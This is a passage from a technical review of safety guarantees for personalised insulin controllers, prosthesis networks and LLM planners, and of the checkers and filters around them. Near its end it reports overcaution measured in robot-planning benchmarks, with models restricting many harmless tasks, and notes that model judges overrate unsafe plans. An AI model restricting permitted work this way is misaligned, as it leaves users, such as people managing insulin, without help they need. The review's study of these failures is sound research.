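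Convergence does not imply safety. The glucose dynamics G′ = −0.025(G − 60) are contracting, but from any starting point glucose would settle at 60 mg/dL, which is too low. Kashani and colleagues note that meals and exercise can still cause large excursions in a contracting system. Minimising a risk score also does not enforce a limit, and the settings tried along the way could be worse than the original ones. A safety proof would need a single set that is forward invariant under every permitted setting. Proving each setting safe separately would not be enough, because a state that is safe under one setting might be unsafe under the next.

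In a test on 100 virtual adults with varying meals and insulin sensitivity, time in range was 2 percentage points higher with adaptation than without it after 4 weeks, 3 points higher after 8 and almost 4 after 17, when it reached 71.2%. Time below range hardly differed, at 1.45% with adaptation and 1.44% without. An older method that scales only the total amount of insulin cut time below range to 0.99% but left time in range almost unchanged. The new method therefore mainly reduced high glucose, which is worthwhile, but the results don't support a claim that it protects better against lows.

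### Learning one person's response

A controller can also learn how a particular person responds to insulin and account for the uncertainty in its predictions. In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for people who inject insulin several times a day. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and the variance is usually larger for situations unlike those in the training data.

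With only a few days of data, such a model can learn that more insulin raises glucose, perhaps because the patient took large doses with large meals. Cai and colleagues prevent this by splitting the prediction into a straight-line part and a flexible part. They calculate a limit on how steeply the flexible part can slope, and require the straight line to fall more steeply than that as insulin increases. If the flexible part could rise by at most 2 mg/dL per unit of insulin, for example, the straight line would have to fall by more than 2 mg/dL per unit. The predicted mean then always falls with more insulin, and a similar condition makes it rise with more food.

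The software chooses a dose by comparing predicted glucose with a target, with heavier penalties for low glucose and for uncertain outcomes. It also penalises changes from the previous dose for the same meal, caps those changes at 3 units and limits the dose according to insulin on board.

On ten virtual adults, the method learned for two days and then set meal doses for two more. With carbohydrate counts wrong by up to 30%, median time in range was 90.1%, compared with 85.9% for a standard bolus calculator. When the background insulin was 20% too low, the method reached 84.7% and the calculator 71.7%. When it was 10% too high, the two were about equal.

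Cai and colleagues also ran the software on hospital records from 40 patients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2, without giving any patient the doses it recommended. Its predictions changed in the right direction with insulin and food almost every time, compared with 68% of type 1 cases and 59% of type 2 cases for an unconstrained Gaussian process. For patients with type 1 diabetes, 65% of its meal doses were within 20% of the clinician's, but the records cannot show what would have happened if patients had received its doses when the two differed.

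No theorem guarantees that glucose stays in range. The constraint fixes the direction of insulin's effect but not its size, so a model could satisfy it while predicting that a unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 5 mg/dL when it actually lowers it by 50. Giving that patient 3 more units could lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. The predictions were also rough, with an average error after meals of 34 mg/dL in type 2 patients, which is more than the gap between a healthy level of 100 and the lower limit of 70.

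### Surrounding a personal model with a verified core

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) apply the Simplex idea to insulin. They let the user choose any predictive model, including a neural network, and assume that it might be faulty or malicious. A small trusted core calculates its own dose with a PID controller that uses only current measurements and past insulin. The core then compares how much insulin the model and the PID controller would each have delivered over the past three hours.

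The personal model may deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the core would. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour between meals, the limit is 3 extra units. If the model predicts a meal that never comes, the glucose that the body continually produces should offset the surplus over the next three hours. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose may still go low in the worst case, so the limit reduces the harm but does not guarantee that glucose stays above 70.

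To prove facts about the software, they wrote key functions of the core in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. They found nine bugs, all in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, rather than in the core algorithms. The running program is in Swift, and the translation between the two languages was manual, so its correctness depends on line-by-line copying and unit tests.

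The core also checks whether the body still behaves as expected. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than the calculation allows, the core stops insulin delivery. If this lasts more than two hours, it hands control to the user. Venugopalan and colleagues call this check a biological invariant.

In simulations with 21 virtual people, glucose stayed below 70 all the time when the model gave ten times the correct dose. With the core's limit, the same model left glucose in range 78% of the time. When the model is good, the limit slightly reduces average time in range, from 88.4% to 86.8%, compared with 82.5% for the core's controller alone. For adolescents, however, the limit removed nearly all the benefit of prediction, reducing time in range from 85.2% to 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the core's controller alone.

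Seven people used GlucOS, but only one used it to deliver insulin. In the reported week with the neural network, that person's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70 mg/dL. The core's dose replaced the network's 27% of the time. Over a later 90-day period, the biological invariant failed 9% of the time, for at most 65 minutes in a row. In the one week reviewed by hand, exercise explained every failure lasting half an hour or more.

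The other six used only its alerts for predicted low glucose. Their time below range fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months, but there was no control group, so some of the change could be due to the extra attention. These results from people show that the design is practical, but the evidence that it stops dangerous doses comes from simulation.

### Monitors with personal thresholds

The safety component can also be personalised. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) wrote safety rules in signal temporal logic and left some thresholds unset. One rule is, in effect, that the controller must not increase insulin if glucose is below target and falling and insulin on board is above a threshold β. An optimiser chooses β for each patient from examples of what happens to that patient when the controller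 malfunctions.

A personal threshold makes sense because patients differ greatly in how well they tolerate faults. In simulations of ten patients, the same set of faults led to a hazard in 7% of runs for one patient and 92% for another. For three test patients, monitors with personal thresholds missed 0 to 2% of hazards, while those with thresholds learned from other patients missed 21 to 28%. Both kinds of monitor rarely raised false alarms.

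Detecting a hazard is easier than preventing it. The monitor's warnings came about two hours ahead on average, but it prevented only 54% of hazards when it also corrected the dose. The correction method was deliberately simple, and the simulations excluded meals and exercise, which cause many of the difficulties in real use.

### Repairing a controller for a prosthesis

Personalisation raises the same problem in assistive robots. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained a network to set the ankle angle of a powered lower-leg prosthesis from sensors on the leg. The network learned from a healthy person's walk, and some of its outputs broke safety limits, such as a limit on how much the angle can change between control steps.

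One method changes the weights of one layer so that the limits hold at a chosen set of inputs, while keeping the network's output close to the original training data. It uses the same exact ReLU encoding as the mixed-integer methods described earlier, but the unknowns are now the weights. If the solver finds a solution, the limits are guaranteed to hold at every chosen input, whereas ordinary retraining gives no guarantee even at those inputs.

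The guarantee covers only the inputs used in the repair. For example, if a network computes 6x and its output limit is 10, repairing it at x = 2 could change the 6 to a 5, but at x = 2.1 the output would be 10.5, which is still over the limit. Majd and colleagues repaired their networks at 150 samples and tested them on 2,000 others. Among these unseen samples, the repair corrected 99% of violations of the limit on the angle, 98% of violations of the limit on its change, and 93% of violations of a rule against harmful combinations of joint angles. Retraining did as well on the change limit and nearly as well on the angle limit, but corrected only 76% of the joint-angle violations. The same healthy person then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, using an adapter, and the controller's commands stayed within the limits for angle and change.

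A companion paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, extends the guarantee beyond the samples with a loop like CEGIS, in which a verifier searches near the samples for new violations to repair. For the angle limit, three rounds were enough to prove that every input within a set distance of a sample was safe, but the proof does not cover inputs farther away.

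For a simple limit on the angle, clipping the network's output would guarantee the limit for every input with much less work than repair. Repair is more useful when clipping would make the movement abrupt. Either way, the proof covers only the commands, and a command within the limits could still make someone stumble.

### The trade-off between coverage and performance

A guarantee that covers more people usually has to permit a narrower range of actions. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL and a dose must not take it below 70. If one unit lowers glucose by 20 to 60 mg/dL across the population, the largest dose that is safe for everyone is (200 − 70)/60, or about 2.2 units. In the least sensitive person, this dose lowers glucose only to about 157. If the controller knew that one unit lowered this person's glucose by 20 to 25 mg/dL, it could give 5.2 units and bring glucose to between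 70 and 96.

The safety tube shows the same effect. If the body's rates can be up to 30% lower than average, the tightest limit on the target's speed falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, because two of those rates multiply each other. Allowing for this wider range of bodies therefore halves how quickly the controller may respond to a meal, even for a patient with average rates.

A narrower range requires data from the individual, and the most informative data are often dangerous to collect. Zhou and colleagues found that thresholds learned only from fault-free runs missed the hazard in 9% of simulations. To find better ones, they injected hundreds of faults into simulations of each patient, which nobody could do to a real person. The quality of the personal thresholds is therefore limited by how well the simulation matches the patient.

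Even harmless data can be scarce. The type 1 patients studied by Cai and colleagues had a median of 16 dosing decisions each, fewer than the 19 needed for a conformal bound with a 5% failure rate. Pooling patients' data would solve the shortage, but the guarantee would again be for an average patient.

GlucOS avoids part of this trade-off by keeping broad limits in the core and letting a personal model work within them. The adolescents' results show that choosing those limits still involves the trade-off.

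### When an update needs a new proof

A proof still holds after an update if the update changes nothing the proof assumed to be fixed. The table applies this test to each approach.

| Approach | Fixed in advance | Free to change | What is proved | When to prove again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tube | Control law and limits on bodies and meals | The patient, within those limits | Glucose stays in range in the Bergman model | When a patient or meal falls outside the limits |
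| Adaptive settings | Controller, risk score and permitted settings | Two settings, every day | Settings converge, if contraction and other assumptions hold | When the controller or risk score changes |
| Constrained Gaussian process | Direction of insulin and food effects | The model of the patient, after each dose | Predictions move in the right direction | When the form of the model changes |
| GlucOS | Core software and the rule that limits the model | The predictive model | Key core functions meet their specifications | When the core's code changes |
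| Policy repair | All layers except one | One layer's weights, during repair | Outputs meet the limits at chosen inputs, or near them with a verifier | After any later change to the weights |

Sometimes rechecking the conditions of an existing theorem is enough. If a patient's resting glucose falls from 80 to 72 mg/dL, the body's pull away from 70 becomes five times weaker, and the largest insulin effect allowed at that boundary of the tube drops from 0.004 to 0.0008. The theorem is still valid, but the old controller gains may no longer meet its conditions. A neural controller with its own learned certificate, like the one from Arizona State, needs more work because retraining changes the function that the verifier has to check.

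Even an approach that needs no new proof for software updates needs a check like the biological invariant while the device is in use, because a patient's body can change without anyone noticing. Engineers do know when they have changed the software, so they can rerun a proof before releasing it.

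## How safe are the plans that language models produce?

The controllers described so far take numbers as input, so a user cannot tell them about a pregnancy or half an hour of interval training planned for this afternoon. An LLM planner can take such information in ordinary words. It is a large language model that turns a request and its context into a sequence of actions or settings. It works above the controller and does not replace it. In a robot, the planner chooses steps such as "open the drawer" and other software moves the arm. In an insulin system, it suggests meals, extra doses and changes to the glucose target.

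*Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes three situations in which a user needs a plan that nobody tested in advance. The user may want to do something unusual, such as exercise, their body may change for months, as in pregnancy, or the day may not go as planned, as when they decide at 6 pm to eat tiramisu. Classical planners handle continuous quantities such as glucose badly, and reinforcement learning has to relearn when the body changes. A language model's training text probably includes advice on many such situations, and the model can write a new plan in about a minute.

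One plan in the experiment sets the glucose target to 110 mg/dL at 6 am, schedules three meals with doses, specifies when the user should take a correction, and lowers the target to 90 mg/dL at 10 pm. The doses in such a plan are the user's input, u_ex, which caused problems for certificates based on an average user.

### A wrong sign in a dosing sum

The same group's first attempt shows that a fluent answer can be dangerous. In *CPS-LLM*, Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023, six worked examples of meal doses, then asked for the insulin dose for 45 g of carbohydrate, with a carbohydrate ratio of 5 g per unit and 2 units of insulin on board. The correct dose is 45/5 − 2 = 7 units. The model added the insulin on board instead of subtracting it and recommended 11. For someone with that ratio, the 4 extra units would lower glucose by roughly 80 mg/dL.

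To fix this, they fine-tuned the model on examples that pair an insulin-on-board curve with the coefficients of the equations behind it. The tuned model reproduced such curves with an error of about 6%. In simulated meals, it gave the safest doses of three methods. The untuned model caused more low glucose than a user with an ordinary bolus calculator.

### 102 requests about insulin

The 2025 experiment extends this from single doses to whole days. It first tests three models as planners on their own: o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Llama 2. It then tests a combined system, which works as follows:

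1. Software fits the coefficients of an insulin model to the user's recent data.
2. A fine-tuned Llama 2 predicts how the user's insulin on board will develop.
3. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, turns the request and the prediction into a plan.
4. A simulator runs the plan for 24 hours on a virtual patient with the fitted coefficients.
5. If the plan fails, a person types the result into the chat and asks for another. If the planner has not found a safe plan after two rounds of this, the system gives up and shuts down automated delivery.

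The table gives the share of requests that ended in a plan the simulator classified as safe. There were 20 everyday requests, such as planning meals for a day trip, and 102 open-ended ones, 34 for each of the three situations above.

| Planner | Everyday requests | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 20% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% | 40.2% |
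| Combined system with Llama 2 | 100% | 91.2% |
| – without the simulator's feedback | 75% | 61.8% |
| – without fine-tuning | 100% | 39.2% |
| – without examples of the insulin equations for the chatbot | 85% | 81.4% |
| – without feedback on the plan's length | 100% | 87.2% |
| Combined system with Phi 2, a smaller model | 90% | 69.6% |

On open-ended requests, feedback without fine-tuning did no better than Llama 2 alone. Feedback helps only if the planner can then produce a better plan. Fine-tuning helped most on requests where the user's body had changed, which made up nearly a third of the open-ended requests.

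With fine-tuning, much of the benefit of feedback may simply come from having another try. The combined system succeeded on the first attempt for 67% of open-ended requests. If a second attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the first, 89% would succeed within two attempts, close to the 91.2% observed.

Producing a new plan took 1 minute 2 seconds on average, give or take 45 seconds. This is fast enough for managing insulin, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel nearly two kilometres in that time. The plans also required fewer user actions, about six a day compared with eight or nine for the unaided models.

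The fail-safe shut down the Llama 2 system on 8.4% of open-ended requests, close to the 8.8% for which the system found no safe plan. The Phi 2 system found a safe plan for 69.6% of requests, but its fail-safe acted on only 11.2%, which leaves about 19% unaccounted for. Banerjee and Gupta state that any plan is safe if the system is not in its fail-safe mode, but these figures suggest that the fail-safe missed some unsafe plans.

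### How much the experiment can show

The scores for the unaided models are probably a poor guide to how well those models perform in general. Oddly, o4-mini, released in 2025, did much worse than a model from 2023. Each of the three models correctly answered only a quarter of 24 short questions about doses and insulin action, although half the questions were like "what dose covers 30 g at a ratio of 15?" The appendix also attributes to o4-mini the same mistaken formula and 11 units that the 2024 paper attributes to Llama 2, in nearly the same words.

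Some of the prompts may be at fault. The sample request about exercise gives a carbohydrate ratio of 0.36. With that ratio, the paper's formula gives a dose of 19 units of insulin for a 7 g snack before subtracting insulin on board, enough to kill someone whose glucose is already 85 mg/dL. A good planner should question the ratio, but if it is there by accident, the test is measuring something other than planning.

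The paper's safety criterion is "glucose is always above 70" in signal temporal logic, but the test passes any plan with less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL. That allows up to 57 minutes. The test sets no limit on how low glucose may go and does not apply the clinical limit on time below 54 mg/dL, so a plan that held a patient at 40 mg/dL for three quarters of an hour would pass.

The separate check for nonsensical answers is even more lenient. It flags glucose targets only below 20 mg/dL, so a life-threatening target of 30 would pass. This is how o4-mini could have a nonsense rate of 0% on open-ended requests while 85% of its plans were unsafe.

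A plan that passes in simulation may still be unsafe for the real patient, because it is tested on a virtual patient whose coefficients come from past data. When Banerjee and Gupta replayed real patients' records through such models, the typical error was 11 to 13, presumably in mg/dL, so a simulated low of 75 could easily be a real low of 64. They also note that the effect of exercise on glucose dynamics is still poorly characterised. Passing a simulation fitted to ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that an exercise plan is safe, and exercise was their main example of an unusual action.

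A comparison of glucose outcomes needs checking before anyone relies on it. With the combined system, simulated patients spent 81% (±12) of the time in range and 3% (±2) below it. The Arizona State group had reported the same figures a year earlier for its neural controller, which had no language model. The ± values in the comparison's other two rows also match those for the earlier paper's other two controllers. The plans' glucose targets averaged 75 mg/dL (±13), so some were probably below the lower limit of 70. Banerjee and Gupta count these settings as novel actions, but a target so close to the limit leaves almost no room for sensor error.

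They also report that 89.1% of the combined system's plans for open-ended requests are "guaranteed" safe. For each plan, they train a neural Lyapunov-barrier function and call the plan guaranteed if the training loss reaches zero, within a tolerance of 0.01, in fewer than 300 passes. But zero loss at the training points does not prove that a plan is safe, as the earlier example with the sine term showed. They are more cautious in their section on risks, where they acknowledge that nobody can currently give safety guarantees for language models and that using the models in medicine without such guarantees is a significant risk that has to be prevented for now.

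### Do newer models plan more safely?

*Guardian Angels in the Wild*, a 2026 workshop paper, extends the test to 200 scenarios in four domains: self-driving vehicles, insulin delivery, homes with several devices, and meetings. Each scenario specifies which tasks depend on which, what has priority, and which events should trigger a new plan. The model writes a complete plan in a structured format, and a simulator checks the plan before it is carried out. Leading models did well on easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones that involved several devices. These results are more encouraging than the 14.7% figure, and they point to interactions between tasks as the source of difficulty.

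Larger tests with robots support the same conclusion. For *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 12,279 tasks in which a program can determine exactly whether a plan is dangerous. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but creates a danger, which the robot can avoid by putting the knife in a drawer and closing it. The model is told that a child is near the table but is given no rule explaining why this matters.

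On 1,044 of the harder tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced a workable plan 99.6% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 was the safest of 23 models, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous, compared with more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Zhang and colleagues separate two abilities. Let F be the share of tasks with a workable plan, and SI the share in which the model avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. Across all 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely is very close to

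S = F × SI

Between Llama's 3-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions, F rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while SI rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Three commercial reasoning models reached an SI of 71 to 81%, so training can improve SI, but the companies have not published enough detail to show how.

Recognising a danger is much easier for these models than planning around it. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked models whether single household actions were safe. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones. They then asked for complete plans in kitchens with an average of 12 hazards, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. If the model had missed each hazard independently at the same 0.8% rate, about 91% of its plans would have been free of hazards. Only 37% were. This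 gap is too large to come only from errors accumulating over a long plan. While planning, the model failed to apply knowledge that it used correctly when asked directly.

Some dangers also give no sign when they occur. In *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a typical failure is to cut raw chicken on a board and then use the same board for salad. Every step works, and no later step can undo the contamination. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained such a silent failure, depending on the model. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the results, steps that could not be carried out fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but silent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. They rose because the feedback did not include them and the extra actions created new opportunities for them. The insulin planner has the same weakness, since its simulator reports time below range but not dangers outside its model.

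The table compares results from unaided models with the best result from extra prompting. For the household tasks, Farag and colleagues added written guidelines and examples of safe plans to the prompt, and asked most models to review the plan. For the kitchen tasks, Lu and colleagues told the model to predict the effects of each action before choosing it.

| Test | Model | Success without help | Success with help |
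|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, goal reached safely | GPT-5 | 81% | – |
| Robot tasks, goal reached safely | Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | – |
| Household tasks, goal reached safely | Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 78% |
| Household tasks, goal reached safely | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 64% |
| Household tasks, goal reached safely | GPT-5 mini | 25% | 53% |
| Kitchen tasks, no error of any kind | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% |
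| Kitchen tasks, no error of any kind | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% |

These percentages are not estimates of how often a robot would hurt someone. Zhang and colleagues selected their harder tasks because other models had failed them, and the kitchen test counts trying to pick up an egg with a full hand as an error. But the models received complete and accurate descriptions of the scene, which a real robot does not have. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, the share completed safely fell by 19 percentage points on average.

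The most recent test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), used newer models and found a different kind of error. The models saw generated images of a robot at work and chose what it should do next from six options: proceed, refuse, ask for information, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. An answer counted as completely correct only if the choice, the explanation of the risk and the proposed action were all right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

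Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra seldom told the robot simply to proceed when a task called for refusal, precautions, more information or human help. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3 to 5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in about 7%. Unnecessary caution was far more common. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49% of the harmless tasks shown in single images and 42% of those shown in sequences. Even when the models identified the risk and chose the right response, they sometimes proposed inadequate handling. In sequences that required precautions, this happened in 27% of such cases for GPT-6 Astra and 20% for Claude Opus 5.5.

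An overly cautious planner is a nuisance in a household robot, but it can harm someone who uses insulin. The user's glucose stays high if the planner recommends no dose, and a planner that defers every difficult case to the user leaves them with the work they wanted help with.

The failure rates of 60 to 85% in the insulin experiment therefore should not be applied to current models. A frontier model of late 2026 would almost certainly subtract the insulin on board. But a planner that is good at reaching a goal can still produce unsafe plans at a rate that would be unacceptable in a medical device. It is uncertain how often current models would do so with insulin, because the household, kitchen and robot tests describe the world in discrete steps or still images, whereas glucose levels and the motion of cars change continuously, and a dose can be too high or too low by any amount.

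### Can a language model judge the plan?

Human review of every plan is slow, so many researchers use a second language model as the judge. The Guardian Angels benchmark began as *LLMs as Guardian Angels* (2025), a FURI student project at Arizona State University that developed such a judge partly to reduce human oversight. The later benchmark paper compared a language-model judge with human reviewers. The two agreed on easy tasks, but the judge consistently rated plans too highly on hard, safety-critical ones. The error matters most on hard tasks because planners also fail most often on them.

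Model judges are more accurate when they are given the correct answer. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct response to each task along with the response to grade. It agreed with the human consensus in 93% of cases, while two human experts agreed with each other in 99%. Of the responses that the humans had rejected, GPT-5 approved 4.5% for single images and 5.9% for sequences. The weakest of the five judges approved 12 to 14%. A judge with GPT-5's accuracy is adequate for comparing models in a benchmark, but it would have no correct answer to consult when checking a planner in daily use, because the safe plan isn't known in advance.

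Results are mixed when models check their own work. Nguyen found in *VerAct* that self-checking reduced performance by 41% in tasks with limits such as a maximum dose of medication. Most of the errors came from confusion about time (63%) or arithmetic (34%), and an insulin planner must get both right. A checker that used explicit rules instead allowed no violations, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. In the kitchen test, asking models to review their drafts against a checklist raised GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans from 13% to 35% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 11% to 44%, though more than half of each model's reviewed plans still contained an error. The review made little difference to the three open models.

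### A success rate is not a guarantee

The combined insulin system's 91.2% is 93 requests out of 102. If these were a random sample of what users ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 5% to 16%. Even the perfect score on 20 everyday requests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. These rates apply only to similar requests, but the main reason to use a language model is to handle requests that nobody anticipated.

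A safety guarantee would have to cover every plan the system carries out. Whether it holds depends on the checker and the fail-safe, not on the planner's success rate.

If the checker makes mistakes, the share of approved plans that are unsafe depends on the planner's success rate. Suppose a checker approves every safe plan and one unsafe plan in 20. If 91.2% of a planner's proposals are safe, about 0.5% of the approved plans are unsafe. If only 14.7% are safe, as with o4-mini alone, 22% of the approved plans are unsafe. Repeated attempts increase the risk, because each new proposal is another chance for the checker to approve an unsafe plan. A sound checker would approve no unsafe plans from either planner, but the weaker planner would leave its user without a plan more often.

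## Which guarantees can a system with an LLM planner have?

The most direct guarantee would come from verifying the language model itself, with the reachability methods that work for small controllers. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) calls this impractical because such models typically have over 10 billion parameters, far more than any controller in the closed-loop competition. A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. The over-approximation would therefore grow over hundreds of steps before the robot moved.

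Text input is a harder problem than the model's size. Reachability analysis starts from a set of inputs, usually a box, but no box contains every way to ask for a bowl of soup while excluding all other requests. Checking requests one by one is not feasible either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of 20 tokens. Proofs that small changes in input cause only small changes in output suit a controller, which should respond similarly to similar states. They do not help with a planner, which has to respond very differently to "give her the soup" and "don't give her the soup". *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) points out that language models lack the limits on output and on sensitivity to input that proofs about learned controllers rely on.

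A proof also needs a specification. For cruise control, the specification is an inequality about the gap between two cars. The request "bring the hot soup to the child quickly" contains no inequality, so someone has to decide how hot is too hot, how soon is soon enough and whether a spill counts as a failure.

Engineers therefore leave the language model unverified and prove properties of the software around it. They have four main ways to do this, which differ in whether the model produces a plan, a few settings, direct commands or the specification. The soup request shows how these compare. Suppose the soup is at 80 °C and the robot could hit someone, spill the soup or serve it hot enough to scald the child.

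### A checker accepts or returns the plan

SafePilot treats each plan as a proposal and works as follows:

1. The user describes the task in a fixed format, with the rules in ordinary English.
2. A language model translates the rules into logical formulas, and a human expert approves or rejects them.
3. The language model writes a complete plan.
4. A verifier checks the plan. It uses the solver Z3 for rules about single steps, such as whether a block is free to pick up, and the software library Spot for rules about the order of events.
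5. If the plan breaks a rule, the software names the faulty step and the rule and asks for a new plan. It gives up after a set number of attempts, 20 in the main tests.

In one test, a driver had to visit cities C and D before going to G. The first plan reached G in five moves without visiting D. The verifier rejected it, and the next plan took 11 moves and visited both cities first.

For harder tasks, SafePilot splits the goal into parts and plans each one separately. It estimates difficulty from the language model's token probabilities. If one part fails repeatedly, SafePilot goes back and changes an earlier part.

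Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems and 50 navigation problems. It solved more of them than any simpler version of the system did. Telling the LLM which rule its plan had broken worked better than only reporting that the plan was invalid, and a single attempt almost never succeeded when there were many blocks. SafePilot still succeeded less often as the number of blocks rose from 5 to 13. The tests used two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model would probably need fewer attempts. A six-joint robot arm also carried out one of the verified plans.

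Any plan that SafePilot outputs satisfies the approved formulas, whichever language model writes it, but Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that SafePilot will output a plan. The user has to trust the formulas, the description of what each step does, and the robot's ability to carry out each step.

A language model can also write a small controller for a verifier to check. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), two language models wrote all the weights of small networks for three simulated environments. A program called Storm computed the exact probability that each network would meet its requirement. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability at the first attempt. In one case, adjusting a network to match a set of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. After one round of feedback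 from Storm, the network met the requirement again. This suggests that a network with high accuracy still needs verification.

In the soup example, a user might add a rule that the robot must not serve anything above 50 °C. The plan "pick up the bowl, carry it, serve it" then fails, and a new plan has to include waiting for the soup to cool. If another rule sets a deadline of two minutes, no plan can satisfy both rules, because the soup cools too slowly. SafePilot would report a failure after 20 attempts, without establishing whether a valid plan exists. The proof doesn't cover spilling, because the plan treats "carry the bowl" as a single step and doesn't specify speed or acceleration.

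### The model adjusts settings within fixed limits

A certified controller can also control all of the robot's movement, while the language model changes only a few of the controller's settings. If the controller's safety proof covers every permitted value of those settings, the robot stays safe whichever permitted values the model sets.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) presents AlphaAdj, a system that adjusts α in the barrier condition h′ ≥ −αh, where a larger α lets the robot approach obstacles faster. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives images from the robot's camera and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield. The software converts the rating into a value of α, up to a maximum that depends on distance and speed.

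As long as α stays below a fixed maximum, the earlier proof still applies, and h stays positive however often the model changes its rating. The same set is forward invariant under every setting, which was not true of the adaptive insulin settings discussed earlier. The maximum also matters because a digital controller holds each command for a short time T. In the earlier example with x′ = u and a limit at 10, each step multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − αT in the worst case, so α must not exceed 1/T. For a controller that acts 60 times a second, α can be at most 60 per second.

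AlphaAdj's language model takes 0.158 seconds on average to return a rating, or about nine control steps. The controller uses the most recent rating in the meantime. To save time, the software reads the rating from the probabilities of the next token, without having the model write out an answer.

With AlphaAdj, the robot left 0.405 metres more space for a person than for a harmless object in the same place. Controllers that used only geometry left the same space for both. In cluttered scenes where a person moved unexpectedly, all the geometric controllers collided, while AlphaAdj did not. Chen and Chandra also ran AlphaAdj on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot.

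The barrier condition accounts only for the robot's own movement, so the proof does not rule out a collision with someone who steps in front of it. The extra space helps then, but the evidence for this comes from experiments. If the model mistook a child for a box, the robot would pass too close but would not hit the child if the child stood still.

Limits on settings can prevent spills too. Suppose the bowl is 16 cm across and the soup is 2 cm below the rim. If the robot accelerates at *a* m/s², the soup rises at one edge by about 8*a*/9.8 cm, and a sudden start can double this. With a limit of 1 m/s², the soup rises by at most about 1.6 cm and stays in the bowl. The language model can respond to "quickly" by choosing the fastest permitted setting, but cannot exceed the limit. However, the robot could still serve the soup at 80 °C, because temperature is not one of the settings.

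Du and Chan give a more general argument for fixed limits. If the model's choice of setting is wrong by at most δ, and a change of one unit in the setting changes the controller's command by at most L, then the command is wrong by at most Lδ. A controller that tolerates disturbances of this size keeps the system near its target. They call this a design template, not a theorem, since each system still needs its own proof. A language model has no natural limit on δ, but fixed limits on the settings provide one.

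### A filter corrects the model's commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs a robot's next movements, without a written plan to check. A safety filter can still correct each command before the robot carries it out. *Your Model Already Knows*, a 2026 paper on such filters, describes earlier filters that prevent collisions and others that enforce rules about what objects mean to people.

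Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier-function filter on a real Franka robot arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. All the models learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives results from 20 runs per task and model, with the sponge task first in each pair.

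| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Safe success, π0.5 | Safe success, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Direct path only | Yes | 100% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths without obstacles in the way | Yes | 100% | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Several routes around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but on its own it left the robot unable to finish most tasks. It pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, where the VLA's commands were unreliable. Retraining on demonstrations with more varied paths largely solved this problem, but the filter was still necessary. Without it, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in only 65 to 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 35 to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

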